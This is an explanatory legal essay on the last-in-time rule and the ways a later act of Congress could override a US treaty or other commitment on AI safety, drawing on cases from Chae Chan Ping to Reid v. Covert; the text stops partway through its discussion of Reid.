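# Can Congress Undo a US Commitment to an International AI Safety Agreement?

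## What a treaty is in American law and in international law

If the United States joined an international AI safety agreement as a binding treaty, the agreement would have effects under both international law, which governs what countries owe one another, and American law, which governs what courts, agencies and companies inside the United States must do. A later Congress could undo the commitment only in American law, where a new act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty that conflicts with it. Under international law, the United States would still owe the other parties what it promised, and it would be in breach if it followed the statute instead. To end that obligation, it would have to withdraw, usually by giving notice under the treaty's terms.

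In American law, a ratified treaty has the same rank as a federal statute, but it does not become one. It is also a promise to other countries, and Congress cannot repeal that promise.

### Equal rank with statutes

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal statutes, and treaties the "supreme Law of the Land." Treaties are included because states had failed to honor them. Under the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, Congress could make treaties but relied on state legislatures to carry them out. The peace treaty of 1783 promised British creditors that they could collect what Americans owed them, but many legislatures openly flouted that promise, according to Justia's *Treaties as Law of the Land*. Virginia had let its citizens discharge British debts by paying depreciating paper money into the state treasury. In *Ware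 v. Hylton* (1796), the Supreme Court struck down the Virginia law because the treaty outranked it.

The clause therefore places treaties above state law. *Foreign Treaties in the Federal Courts*, published by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, notes that the clause does not rank treaties against federal statutes. The Supreme Court resolved that question in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), putting the two "on the same footing", with neither superior to the other.

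Still, a statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress, while a treaty never goes to the House of Representatives. The framers chose this deliberately. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, James Wilson of Pennsylvania moved to require the House's approval for treaties, and his motion lost by ten states to one. The delegates also rejected a proposal that no treaty should be binding until Congress had enacted it as a law. They knew that arrangement from England, where the monarch made treaties alone but only Parliament could turn their provisions into domestic law.

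Michael Ramsey, a law professor, writes in the Heritage Foundation's *The Treaty Clause* that the delegates also expected that Congress would simply repeal an unwise statute, whereas an unwise treaty would remain a binding international commitment and be hard to undo. He says this is partly why they made treaties harder to adopt, by requiring the approval of two thirds of the senators present.

### Who signs, who consents, who ratifies

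The President's diplomats negotiate and sign the text, but with most modern treaties, signing does not yet bind the country to the terms. The main rules on making, keeping and ending treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not defeat its object and purpose while ratification is pending, unless the state makes clear that it will not join.

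The President then sends the treaty to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can report it to the full chamber or decline to act. There is no deadline. Unlike a bill, a treaty stays before the Senate from one Congress to the next until the Senate takes final action on it or returns it to the President, according to *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. If the treaty reaches a final vote, it is on a "resolution of ratification", which needs the support of two thirds of the senators present.

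That resolution gives the Senate's consent to the treaty but, despite its name, does not ratify it. The President then decides whether to ratify. Arthur Rynearson, who drafted treaty conditions for senators, says in the U.S. Senate's interview *Arthur J. Rynearson on the Senate in the Treaty-Making Process* that the Senate "has no power to ratify treaties". Even the Federal Judicial Center mistakenly describes treaties as "ratified by the Senate".

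Ratification itself is a formal act toward the other parties. The Secretary of State prepares an instrument of ratification under the Great Seal. The United States exchanges it with the other country or, if there are many parties, deposits it with a body such as the United Nations. Once the treaty is in force, it binds the United States under international law.

The Senate can attach conditions to its consent. A condition may limit an obligation, specify how the treaty is to be interpreted, or declare that the treaty will have no direct effect in American courts. The President cannot ratify the treaty without accepting the conditions.

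### Four forms of commitment

"Treaty" has a narrower meaning in American law than in international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses it for any written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. American lawyers mostly use it only for agreements the Senate has approved, and call other binding ones executive agreements. The United States can therefore class an agreement as an executive agreement even when every other government that joined it considers it a treaty.

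Executive agreements make up more than 90% of US international agreements, according to estimates cited in the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). The main forms of commitment compare as follows.

| Form | Who approves it in the United States | Binding internationally? | Rank in US courts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty (US sense) | The President, after two thirds of the senators present consent | Yes | Equal to a federal statute, if self-executing | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) |
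| Congressional-executive agreement | The President, with an act passed by ordinary majorities of both houses | Yes | Equal to a federal statute, if self-executing | United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (approved 2020) |
| Sole executive agreement | The President alone | Yes | Below a federal statute on matters that belong to Congress | Vietnam peace agreement (1973) |
| Political commitment | The President or other officials | No | None | Helsinki Accords (1975) |

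The popular picture is most accurate for congressional-executive agreements, because they rest on an act of Congress. Congress sometimes authorises a class of agreements in advance and sometimes approves a finished text. Repealing the act could end the agreement's effect in American law, but it would not by itself cancel the promise to the other countries, which is as binding as one made with the Senate's consent.

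The law is unsettled on how freely a President may choose between the two routes. Ramsey argues in the Heritage Foundation essay that the Constitution's drafters meant the Senate procedure to be the only route for important agreements, but thinks the practice in trade is now too settled to overturn. No court has held the two routes fully interchangeable. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement sued because it had never gone through the Senate as a treaty, a federal appeals court declined to decide the issue, holding that the choice of form was a political question. Arms control agreements have mostly gone to the Senate. A 1961 statute generally bars the President from accepting militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments except by treaty or with further legislation.

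Sole executive agreements are the weakest of the binding forms in American courts. Courts have been most willing to uphold them where the President has an independent constitutional power, such as recognising foreign governments, or where Congress has long accepted the practice, as with settling Americans' claims against other countries. Where Congress opposes the agreement and the President's authority is doubtful, the Congressional Research Service considers it unclear whether courts would give it effect.

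### Treaties that work by themselves, and treaties that need a statute

Treaties rank equally with statutes, but American courts apply a treaty provision directly only if it is self-executing, meaning that it works as law without a further statute. The distinction goes back to *Foster v. Neilson* (1829), a dispute over land.

The plaintiff claimed a tract under a grant that Spain had made in 1804, when Spain and the United States both thought they owned the area. Congress considered the area already American by then, which made the grant void, and the Court felt bound to follow Congress on a question of boundaries. The only remaining basis for the claim was the 1819 treaty by which Spain ceded Florida. It provided that certain Spanish grants "shall be ratified and confirmed" to the people in possession. The Court had to decide whether those words confirmed the plaintiff's title or promised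 that somebody would confirm it later.

Chief Justice John Marshall read them as a promise. A treaty, Marshall wrote, is "equivalent to an act of the legislature" when it "operates of itself". But these words seemed to be "the language of contract", and in that case the confirming was a job for Congress. Until Congress did it, the U.S. Supreme Court was "not at liberty to disregard the existing laws". Congress had done nothing for this grant, so the plaintiff lost. (Most of the justices thought the treaty did not reach this land anyway, so the famous passage was only an alternative ground.)

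Four years later Marshall changed course on the same clause. In *United States v. Percheman* (1833) the Court had a translation of the Spanish text, in which the grants "shall remain ratified and confirmed". Under that wording, the treaty itself confirmed the titles, without any act of Congress. Courts today still start from a treaty's wording, and they also give effect to Senate declarations that a treaty is not self-executing. The Senate has attached such declarations frequently since the 1970s.

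Some treaty promises probably need an implementing statute, however they are worded. Lower courts have said this about provisions that spend public money, create crimes or raise taxes, because the Constitution gives those powers to Congress. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on the point. The issue came up as early as 1796, when the Jay Treaty with Britain required appropriations. Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had no right to refuse money for a treaty already in force. James Madison answered that a House with no choice would be "the mere instrument of the will of another department". The House voted the money but also passed a resolution asserting its right to deliberate on any such treaty. Whether Congress has a duty to pass an implementing statute remains unresolved, and no one has found a way to compel it to.

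*Self-Executing Treaties*, an article by the legal scholar Jordan Paust that Cambridge University Press put online in 2017, calls the distinction a "judicially invented notion" that conflicts with the clause making "all Treaties" supreme law. His textual argument is strong. A common reply is that a treaty that courts can't enforce is still supreme law, but Congress and the President have to carry it out. Whoever is right, the courts have used the distinction for nearly two centuries.

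Under the last-in-time rule, when a federal statute and a self-executing treaty provision conflict, US courts apply whichever is later. The Supreme Court confirmed this rule in the 1880s, partly in cases about Chinese immigration. If a provision is not self-executing, Congress has nothing to override. It can decline to pass the implementing statute, or pass it and later repeal it.

### Obligations between countries

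A judge who applies a statute over an earlier treaty decides which rule governs the case under American law. Whether the United States has thereby broken its promise to another country is a separate question, which courts have consistently left to Congress and the President.

Under Article 26 of the Vienna Convention, every treaty in force binds the parties to it, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. An act of Congress is internal law, so even if it gives an American judge sufficient reason to ignore a treaty, it does not excuse the United States to the other parties.

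Article 27 has one narrow exception. Under Article 46, a state can disown its consent to a treaty if giving that consent manifestly violated a fundamental rule of its own law about who may conclude treaties. The exception concerns only how the state joined, so it does not cover a statute passed years later.

The United States has never joined the Vienna Convention. It signed on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon sent the text to the Senate the following year, but the Senate has not consented. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) quotes the State Department's position that many of the convention's provisions are customary international law. Custom consists of the rules that states follow consistently out of a sense of legal obligation, and it binds countries without their signing anything. Stephen Rademaker, however, told the Senate Foreign Relations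 Committee in 2016 that in the Senate's opinion the convention departs from custom "in important respects".

I<br>

That doubt matters little for Articles 26 and 27. The Secretary of State's report to Nixon, included in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), describes Article 27 as restating a long-standing principle of customary law. It adds that the United States had for many years refused to accept other governments' domestic law as an excuse for failing to perform their treaties with it. That record puts the United States in a weak position to offer the same excuse.

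The report also explains how the United States could accept Article 27 and keep the last-in-time rule. When the American delegation voted for the article, it said that each state may still decide which of its own legal rules has "greater internal authority". Congress may therefore rank a new statute above an old treaty in domestic law, but this does not release the United States from the treaty under international law.

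### Three senses of "survive"

A commitment can survive a later act of Congress in three senses. It survives in court if American judges still apply its rule, under international law if it still binds the United States, and in practice if the United States keeps doing what it promised.

Whether a commitment is enforceable in American courts, whether it binds the United States internationally, and whether the government keeps it are separate questions. A later statute can stop American courts from enforcing a treaty while the international obligation continues. Had the House refused to fund the Jay Treaty in 1796, the United States would still have owed the debt to Britain and would have failed to pay it. A political commitment is not legally binding, either in court or internationally, but a government may keep it for years because it wants to.

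## Chinese exclusion, 1880–1889: Congress overrides a treaty and the Supreme Court upholds it

In October 1888 Congress cancelled a right of return that the United States had promised China by treaty. Seven months later, in *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), the Supreme Court agreed that the new statute broke the treaty but enforced the statute anyway. The case is the clearest example of the last-in-time rule because the justices did not try to reconcile the statute with the treaty.

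### The treaties and the return certificates

In 1868 the United States and China agreed to free movement in articles added to an older treaty. Chinese people visiting or living in the United States got the same rights of travel and residence as citizens of the most favored nation, whichever foreign country the United States treated best. Chinese laborers had been coming to California since the gold rush. As their numbers grew, they competed with American workers for jobs, and hostility to them, much of it openly racial, turned violent. In 1878 the convention drafting California's new constitution asked Congress to stop Chinese immigration.

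Many people in and out of Congress thought that restricting immigration while the treaty stood would be a breach of faith, so Congress first paid for commissioners to go to China and renegotiate it. In the resulting compromise, the treaty of November 1880, China agreed that the United States could "regulate, limit, or suspend" the arrival of Chinese laborers but not "absolutely prohibit" it. Laborers already in the United States kept the right "to go and come of their own free will and accord".

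An 1882 act put this into effect by suspending the immigration of Chinese laborers for ten years. It exempted those who had been in the country in November 1880 or who arrived within ninety days of the act. An exempt laborer who wanted to travel abroad could get a certificate from the customs collector at the port, which entitled him to "return to and re-enter the United States". Officials complained that newcomers were passing themselves off as earlier residents, and in 1884 Congress made the certificate the only acceptable proof of the right to return.

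By 1888 the United States and China had negotiated another treaty, this time to stop labor immigration. The Senate asked for amendments, and China had to decide whether to accept them. On 4 September the Secretary of State cabled the American minister in Peking that "Rejection of treaty is reported here" and asked what he knew, according to President Cleveland's *Special Message* to the Senate (1889). Congress passed a bill before China's decision was known. Harper's Weekly, which favored keeping laborers out, complained in October 1888 that the bill "was hurried through Congress in desperate haste." China then refused to ratify the treaty.

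The bill, known as the Scott Act, became law on 1 October. It barred any Chinese laborer who had left the country from returning and declared every certificate "void and of no effect". About 20,000 certificate holders were outside the United States at the time, according to Immigration History's *Scott Act of 1888*.

One of them, Chae Chan Ping, had lived in San Francisco since 1875 and left for China in June 1887 with a certificate. He sailed from Hong Kong on 7 September 1888, more than three weeks before the Scott Act became law, and reached San Francisco on 8 October, a week after it did. The customs collector refused to let him land, solely because of the new act, and the ship's captain kept him on board. He asked the federal circuit court for a writ of habeas corpus, which requires whoever is holding a person to justify the detention to a judge. The court ruled that the captain was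 holding him lawfully, and Chae Chan Ping appealed.

### Hemp, tobacco, passengers and sugar

The Supreme Court could build on an answer that federal courts had developed over the previous 34 years in four disputes about taxes and import duties.

Benjamin Curtis, a Supreme Court justice, decided *Taylor v. Morton* (1855) while sitting on the federal circuit court in Massachusetts. Importers of Russian hemp had paid a duty of $40 a ton under an 1842 tariff act that charged only $25 for hemp from India. In an 1832 treaty, the United States had promised not to charge higher duties on Russian products than on "like" products from other countries. The importers said their hemp was like Indian hemp and asked for the difference back.

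Curtis found nothing in the Supremacy Clause that ranked treaties above or below statutes. He therefore asked who had the power to repeal a treaty as domestic law. The Constitution lets Congress set import duties, and a power to legislate on a subject normally includes the power to repeal the existing law on it. Curtis answered the objection that two thirds of the senators had approved the treaty by saying that the people who repeal a law need not be the people who made it. Parliament, for example, could repeal laws that English kings had made for the colonies. Congress could also declare war, which ends any treaty provision inconsistent with fighting the other party.

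Curtis also thought this power could not belong to the President and the Senate alone, because they could change a treaty only by making another, which required a foreign government's agreement. He refused to believe that the Constitution had left the country in such a "helpless condition". As an example of Congress using the power, he cited a 1798 act that declared the treaties with France no longer binding.

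Curtis held that the tariff act controlled but declined to say whether it broke the treaty. Answering that might require a court to judge whether Russia had broken its own promises or given the United States good reason to stop complying, and he thought such questions "belong to diplomacy and legislation". He also relied on the narrower ground that the treaty clause, like the one in *Foster v. Neilson*, was a promise about how Congress would legislate, so a court could not apply it directly. Congress could have kept that promise just as well by raising the duty on Indian hemp to $40.

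The rule reached the Supreme Court in *The Cherokee Tobacco* (1871). Under an 1866 treaty, people in the Cherokee Nation could sell what they grew or manufactured and owed federal tax only on what they sold outside the Indian Territory, now part of Oklahoma. Elias C. Boudinot and his uncle Stand Watie set up a tobacco factory just inside the Cherokee border. *The Cherokee Tobacco Case* (Heimann 1963) explains that the federal tax was 32 cents on a pound of chewing tobacco that usually sold for 75 cents or more, so an untaxed producer could charge 50 or 60 cents and still make a good profit. But an act of July 1868 had extended the tax to tobacco produced anywhere within the outer borders of the United States, and in 1869 a federal marshal seized the factory.

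The majority thought the conflict was obvious and spent little time on which law should win. They said that the Constitution did not settle the question, cited Curtis, and wrote that "an act of Congress may supersede a prior treaty" and that a treaty could supersede an earlier act. Only four of the nine justices joined this opinion. Three had not heard the argument, and two dissented because they thought Congress would have named the Indian Territory if it had meant to tax it.

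The majority added that if the act had wronged anyone, Congress would presumably "promptly give the proper relief". The following month, the Cherokee council petitioned for a change in the tax laws, warning that its treaties were "now dependent wholly upon the forbearance of the government". Boudinot claimed $98,050 for his losses, and the Court of Claims awarded him $3,000 in 1883, according to Heimann.

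The U.S. Supreme Court gave a fuller explanation in the *Head Money Cases* (1884). Congress had started charging shipowners 50 cents for each foreign passenger they landed, to pay for the care of sick and destitute immigrants. The Dutch ship *Leerdam* arrived in New York with 382 such passengers, and its agents paid $191 and sued to recover it. They argued, among other things, that the charge violated treaties with friendly nations. Justice Samuel Miller doubted that it did, but said the statute would prevail even if they were right.

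Miller described a treaty as first an agreement between nations, and whether they perform it depends on "the interest and the honor of the governments". A country that suffers a breach can negotiate, demand compensation or in the end go to war, but courts have no part in this. A treaty may also give rights to private people, such as a foreigner's right to inherit land. Courts apply those provisions as they would a statute, but that doesn't make them "irrepealable or unchangeable". Statutes need the House's approval and treaties don't, and Miller thought that if this made any difference, it favored the statute.

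The best-known statement of the rule is in *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). New York merchants had paid $21,936 in duties on sugar from the Dominican Republic, while sugar from Hawaii, then an independent kingdom, entered duty-free. In an 1867 treaty, the United States had promised not to charge higher duties on Dominican goods than on like goods from any other country. Justice Stephen Field held that this promise did not stop the United States from making a special bargain with Hawaii, which had given trade concessions in return, and that this was enough to defeat the merchants' claim.

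Field nevertheless added "another and complete answer", which was that the tariff act was later than the Dominican treaty. When a statute conflicts with a self-executing treaty provision, he wrote, "the one last in date will control the other". He said courts should first try to give effect to both, if the wording allows it.

### What the Court conceded to Chae Chan Ping

Chae Chan Ping's lawyers relied mainly on the certificate. They argued that the acts of 1882 and 1884 had offered to let every Chinese laborer in the country return if he left with the right papers. In their view, this offer became binding once a laborer did what it asked, just as an offer of a reward becomes binding once somebody catches the criminal. Chae had given up his residence and taken on the cost and danger of the voyage because of the offer. The lawyers also questioned whether the Constitution gave Congress any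 power to exclude foreigners in peacetime, and called the Scott Act a punishment without a trial.

Field, writing for the Court, admitted that the Scott Act was "in contravention of express stipulations" of the treaties of 1868 and 1880. But the treaties, he wrote, "were of no greater legal obligation than the act of Congress". Congress could repeal legislation that carried out a treaty promise, he reasoned, and it could also repeal or change a promise that took effect without legislation, because such a promise was equivalent to a statute. The later law prevailed in either case, because "the last expression of the sovereign will must control."

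Field added that a country might have good reasons to disregard a treaty, such as an unexpected change in circumstances or a breach by the other side, though he did not accuse China of a breach. He said it was not for judges to decide whether Congress had a good reason, since the Court was "not a censor of the morals" of the rest of the government.

Field rejected the argument from the certificate on other grounds. He treated the power to exclude foreigners as part of being an independent nation, and held that a government could not bargain it away. The certificate was therefore only a permission, which the government could revoke "at any time, at its pleasure". He accepted that some rights outlast the treaty that created them. For example, someone who buys land under a treaty keeps it if Congress later ends the treaty's effect in domestic law. But the right to return to San Francisco was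 personal and could not be sold or passed on, so Field treated it as a hope rather than a right that would survive repeal.

Parts of the opinion are ugly. Field wrote of "vast hordes" of foreigners and said that if Congress considered people "of a different race" a danger to the country, its judgment bound the courts. In a prize-winning student paper, *The Domestic Applicability of International Treaties in the United States*, Tolley (1983) accuses the Court of using the last-in-time rule to justify racial prejudice. That is a fair description of what the rule did here. But Curtis had already arrived at the rule in a dispute over hemp, so it does not depend on those passages.

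### China's remedy

Field also wrote that if China was dissatisfied, it could complain to the President or take whatever other measures it thought its interests required, "and there lies its only remedy".

China was already complaining. According to a later Chinese note in the State Department's published correspondence, its minister in Washington had written in January and February 1889, and again in July, after a new administration had taken office. President Cleveland had signed the Scott Act a few months before the first of these letters, but by the note's account, his outgoing Secretary of State answered only that Cleveland would not approve any legislation that violated a treaty.

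In 1892 the House passed a wider exclusion bill, and China's representative protested that it too would violate the treaties. According to State Department correspondence, an Assistant Secretary of State offered to send the objections to the Senate's foreign relations committee. Congress still passed a ban on the immigration of Chinese laborers that year.

The United States changed its obligations only in 1894, when China agreed to a new treaty that, as Tolley recounts, ended what remained of the old one. So for about six years, American officials enforced the Scott Act while the United States was still bound by the promise to China that the act had broken. China could keep protesting and had to be consulted before the promise could change, but this was of little use to a laborer stuck in Hong Kong with a worthless certificate.

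### Is the rule right?

Scholars disagree about the rule and about which view of it is more common. Tolley argued against the rule in 1983, writing that cases and commentary supported it almost without exception. In *Treaties as Laws*, Ku (2005) offered what he called the first comprehensive defense of the rule and wrote that law professors had criticized it unanimously.

Julian Ku argues that because the Supremacy Clause gives treaties the status of enacted domestic law, they fall under the ordinary principle that a later law displaces an earlier one that contradicts it, unless the Constitution's text or structure indicates otherwise. He finds support in American practice before the Constitution, in the debates over drafting and ratifying it, and in the government's early years. He also thinks the rule is a good compromise because treaties can take effect directly in American courts, which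 makes it easier for the country to take part in international agreements, while an elected Congress keeps control over their domestic effects.

Critics correctly answer that the clause contains no rule that the later law prevails, but it does not put treaties first either. Tolley wants courts to enforce a self-executing treaty against Congress until the United States has withdrawn from it or changed it by the proper procedure. He cites *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), in which the Court inferred that the Constitution outranks a statute. The comparison is weak because the Constitution limits Congress as the source of its powers, which a treaty is not. Ku's argument is stronger on this point because a court needs some way to choose between contradictory laws of equal rank, and it already uses the date to choose between two statutes.

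Another objection is that the rule lets a simple majority undo what two thirds of the senators approved, and involves the House, which the framers deliberately kept out of treaty-making. But the President must also sign the statute, and after a veto it needs two thirds of both houses, a stricter requirement than the treaty had to meet. The rule also lets the President and two thirds of the senators displace an earlier statute by treaty, without the House's consent.

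Some history supports the critics. By Michael Ramsey's account, the framers expected an unwise treaty to be hard to undo, which fits awkwardly with letting the next Congress cancel a treaty's effect in court. But the international obligation remains hard to undo.

The best argument against the rule is that a treaty is a promise to another country. Pitman Potter made it in a 1925 article that Tolley quotes, denying that a country has any "prerogative" to violate its treaties. A country that wants to be free of a treaty can end it in the proper way. This seriously weakens Curtis's claim that the United States would be helpless without the power to override. A country can stay independent without a power to break treaties that are still in force, because some treaties allow withdrawal by notice and other governments sometimes agree to new terms, as China did in 1880 and 1894. Congress could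 have waited for China's answer in 1888.

That does not mean judges should stop Congress from breaking treaties. Curtis pointed out that a foreign government is entitled to have a treaty carried out, but has no say in which American institution is responsible for doing so. The United States could repeal the part of the Supremacy Clause that makes treaties domestic law, and no treaty partner could complain so long as the United States kept its promises some other way. Curtis was also right that courts are badly placed to decide whether another government has broken a treaty. That concern was much less relevant in Chae Chan Ping's case, which involved no such accusation against China.

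Critics also say that the precedents are weaker than their reputation, and here the details matter.

| Case | Did the court find that the statute broke the treaty? | Did the last-in-time rule decide the treaty claim? |
|---|---|---|
| *Taylor v. Morton* (1855) | It declined to say | Yes, alongside a ruling that the clause was not self-executing |
| *The Cherokee Tobacco* (1871) | Yes | Yes, by four votes to two |
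| *Head Money Cases* (1884) | It doubted it | Yes |
| *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888) | No | Only as a second ground |
| *Chae Chan Ping* (1889) | Yes | Yes |

Avi-Yonah (2022) argues in *The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* that the famous sentence in *Whitney* was unnecessary to the result. In his view, the rule rests on the cases of 1871 and 1884, which concerned two disfavored groups, Native Americans and Jewish immigrants. He wants the Court to overrule those cases. *Chae Chan Ping* makes the line of cases stronger than his account suggests, because the justices admitted that the statute conflicted with the treaty and still applied the statute. That case also concerned a third disfavored group, Chinese immigrants.

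Overruling the old cases might change less than expected. Congress has come to rely on the power those cases recognized. By Avi-Yonah's count, it overrode tax treaties, openly or by implication, in five years between 1980 and 1997, and in 1988 it wrote the rule into the tax code. Outside tax, Avi-Yonah thinks courts would still follow a later statute whenever Congress had made its intention to override explicit, through ordinary statutory interpretation and without needing a constitutional rule. This approach would not have helped Chae Chan Ping, because the Scott Act expressly cancelled his certificate, whereas Tolley's would have allowed him ashore.

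## The Paquete Habana (1900) and Reid v. Covert (1957): what the two most cited cases decided

The U.S. Supreme Court had settled the last-in-time rule by 1889, but people often cite two later cases for it, *The Paquete Habana* (1900) and *Reid v. Covert* (1957). *The Paquete Habana* concerns unwritten international custom, which ranks below statutes in American courts, and *Reid* concerns the Constitution, which ranks above every international agreement. Neither case established that Congress can override a treaty, and neither involved a conflict between a treaty and an act of Congress.

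### Two boats full of live fish

The *Paquete Habana* was a 43-foot fishing sloop with a crew of three that worked the coast of Cuba, then a Spanish colony. It left Havana on 25 March 1898, fished for twenty-five days off the western end of the island and started home with about two tons of live fish. While it was at sea, the United States went to war with Spain and blockaded the north coast of Cuba. The crew knew of neither until the blockading ships stopped them. An American gunboat captured the sloop on 25 April, eleven miles from Havana.

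Two days later the Navy captured a second fishing boat, the *Lola*, heading for the port of Bahia Honda. The crew of another American ship had told the *Lola*'s crew the day before that they could land there. Neither boat carried weapons, and neither crew resisted.

A federal court in Florida condemned both boats as prizes of war, and they sold at auction for $490 and $800. The judge was not satisfied that fishing boats were exempt from capture "without any ordinance, treaty or proclamation". The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that international custom exempted the boats, and it ordered the return of the sale proceeds, with damages. In a second case of the same name, in 1903, the Court decided that the damages were too high and that the United States should pay them, rather than the naval officers who had captured the boats.

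Justice Horace Gray spent most of the 1900 opinion proving that the custom existed. He began with orders that Henry IV of England gave his admirals in 1403 and 1406, then cited a truce for the herring season of 1521, French and British wartime orders, American conduct in the Mexican War and a Japanese ordinance of 1894. He then quoted writers on international law from across Europe and from Argentina. He found no instance after some British orders of 1806 and 1810 in which any country had denied the exemption to boats honestly engaged in coastal fishing.

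Chief Justice Melville Fuller, dissenting with two other justices, was not persuaded that this was a rule of law. He quoted John Marshall, who in 1814 had described a similar wartime practice as "a guide which the sovereign follows or abandons at his will".

### Where custom ranks

Gray wrote that international law "is part of our law" and that courts must apply it when someone's rights depend on it. If no treaty covers the point and there is "no controlling executive or legislative act or judicial decision", courts must turn to the customs and usages of civilized nations.

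In that sentence, Gray told judges to look to custom last, after treaties and acts of Congress. He did not say whether a treaty or an act of Congress prevails when the two conflict. He had no reason to, because he had found neither a treaty nor an act of Congress that decided whether the Navy could take these boats.

The sentence does support the narrower point that an act of Congress on a subject displaces custom in an American court. Under Gray's wording, even an act older than the custom does so, since custom applies only where there is no controlling act. This would make custom weaker than a self-executing treaty provision, which prevails over earlier statutes.

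The word "executive" has caused more argument, because it could mean that a President may set custom aside in American courts without Congress. The case did not test this reading, because the government had never ordered the captures. President McKinley had proclaimed the blockade under "the law of nations". When the admiral in command asked for permission to detain fishing crews, the Secretary of the Navy allowed it only for boats that tried to run the blockade or seemed likely to help the enemy.

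Akerman (2008) argues in *Brown v. United States, the Paquete Habana, and the Executive* that Gray's Court misread Marshall's 1814 opinion as supporting a presidential power to violate custom. In Akerman's view, Marshall meant that the executive needs express permission from Congress even to do what custom allows. If that is right, the President has much less freedom to act than Gray's wording suggests. Congress keeps its power over custom on either reading.

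However, Congress can override custom, like a treaty, only in domestic law. Gray quoted the Court's earlier statement that "no single nation can change the law of the sea." If Congress had ordered the Navy to seize fishing boats, American judges would presumably have upheld the seizures, but Spain would still have had a valid complaint under international law.

### AI norms that nobody has written down

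Some norms about AI might exist only as shared practice. For example, governments might come to test powerful systems before release, or to prevent software from launching a nuclear weapon on its own. Such a practice is binding as custom only if states follow it because they believe the law requires it.

That standard is hard to meet. Gray had nearly five centuries of evidence and still failed to convince three of his colleagues. William Hall, one of the English writers he cited, had noticed that no state seemed to have spared fishing boats when doing so was inconvenient. The same doubt would arise about AI. If a government tests its models because it fears an accident, that does not show that it feels legally bound. Better evidence would be a government that kept to the practice when it could gain by stopping, and said that it did so because of a legal duty. Companies' practices among themselves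 count for little, since custom comes from the conduct of states.

If an AI norm did become custom, an American court might apply it without a treaty or a Senate vote, as the Court did for the fishermen. But a single act of Congress on the subject, possibly one already in force, would be enough to displace it.

The fishermen also had an advantage because the government itself had taken their boats. A norm about how governments should behave would give a court little to enforce against a private AI company. For these reasons, custom is the least secure legal basis for an AI commitment in American courts.

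### The courts-martial of Clarice Covert and Dorothy Smith

*Reid v. Covert* concerned two civilians tried by court-martial for killing their husbands. Clarice Covert killed hers, an Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England, and Dorothy Smith killed hers, an Army officer, at a post in Japan. Congress had extended military law to everyone "accompanying the armed forces" abroad. The courts-martial convicted both women of murder, despite considerable evidence that Smith was insane, and sentenced them to life imprisonment. Neither woman had the grand jury indictment or jury trial that she would have had in a civilian court.

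A military appeals court reversed Covert's conviction because of errors over her insanity defense. While she was waiting for a second court-martial, a federal judge ruled that the military could not try a civilian and ordered her release. Smith's father asked another federal judge to free his daughter and lost.

In June 1956 the Supreme Court upheld military trial for both women. The majority held that the jury guarantees did not protect Americans whom their government tried abroad for crimes committed there. It relied partly on *In re Ross* (1891), which had approved the trial of a sailor by an American consul in Japan. The Court then reheard the cases and in 1957 ruled for the women. According to Brittany Warren's *The Case of the Murdering Wives*, this is the only time the Court has published an opinion and then reached a different result in the same litigation.

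In Reid v. Covert (1957), six justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted for the women but did not all agree on the reasons. Hugo Black, writing for a plurality of four, concluded that the government must obey the Constitution wherever it acts against American citizens, and that it could not try soldiers' families in military courts in peacetime.

Felix Frankfurter and John Marshall Harlan each wrote separately and agreed only that Congress could not subject civilian dependents to court-martial for capital crimes in peacetime. Frankfurter left open whether it could do so for lesser crimes or with other civilians. Harlan, the only member of the new majority who had joined the 1956 opinions, said he now thought their reasoning was unsound, but he did not accept that every constitutional guarantee automatically protects Americans everywhere. In 1960 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the ruling on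 civilian dependents to noncapital crimes.

### The government's argument from the agreements

The government cited international agreements to justify the courts-martial. A 1942 executive agreement with Britain gave American military courts exclusive jurisdiction over crimes committed there by American servicemen or their dependents. In return, the United States promised that those courts would be willing and able to punish offenses against British law. A similar arrangement applied in Japan. The government argued that military trials were a "necessary and proper" means of carrying out these agreements, so Congress could provide for them even though they lacked a jury.

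The precedent of *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) gave this argument some support. Lower courts had struck down a federal law protecting migratory birds, on the view that the subject belonged to the states. The United States then made a treaty with Great Britain to protect the birds, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. The Supreme Court upheld that law. Justia explains that a treaty can thus let Congress pass measures that it could not have passed without one.

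Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote the opinion, also made a remark that worried people for decades. Under the Supremacy Clause, federal statutes are supreme law if Congress makes them "in Pursuance" of the Constitution, but treaties need only be made "under the Authority of the United States". Holmes thought it "open to question" whether that second phrase required more than the correct formalities. If it did not, the President and the Senate might be able to take away a constitutional right by treaty. Holmes immediately added that treaties did have limits, and that this one did not contradict any prohibition in the Constitution.

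Senator John Bricker of Ohio wanted an amendment to remove the doubt. Section 1 of the version before the Senate in 1953 would have given no effect to a treaty provision that "denies or abridges any right enumerated in this Constitution". Some supporters, alarmed by draft conventions under discussion at the United Nations, wanted to go further and keep treaties out of domestic affairs altogether.

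Attorney General Herbert Brownell opposed the Bricker amendment in testimony to a Senate committee (Brownell, 1953). He said that federal courts would already strike down a treaty that overrode the Bill of Rights, and he quoted a series of Supreme Court opinions in support. The sponsors fairly replied that if this was already the law, the Constitution might as well say so. Brownell answered that nobody had found a way to word it without endangering useful treaties. The amendment never became part of the Constitution, but the argument over it was still recent when the Court reheard the two women's cases.

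### Why Black mentioned statutes that make treaties "null"

Black answered the government that no agreement with a foreign nation can give Congress, or any other branch, a power that is "free from the restraints of the Constitution". He still had to explain the difference in wording that Holmes had noticed, and he made three arguments.

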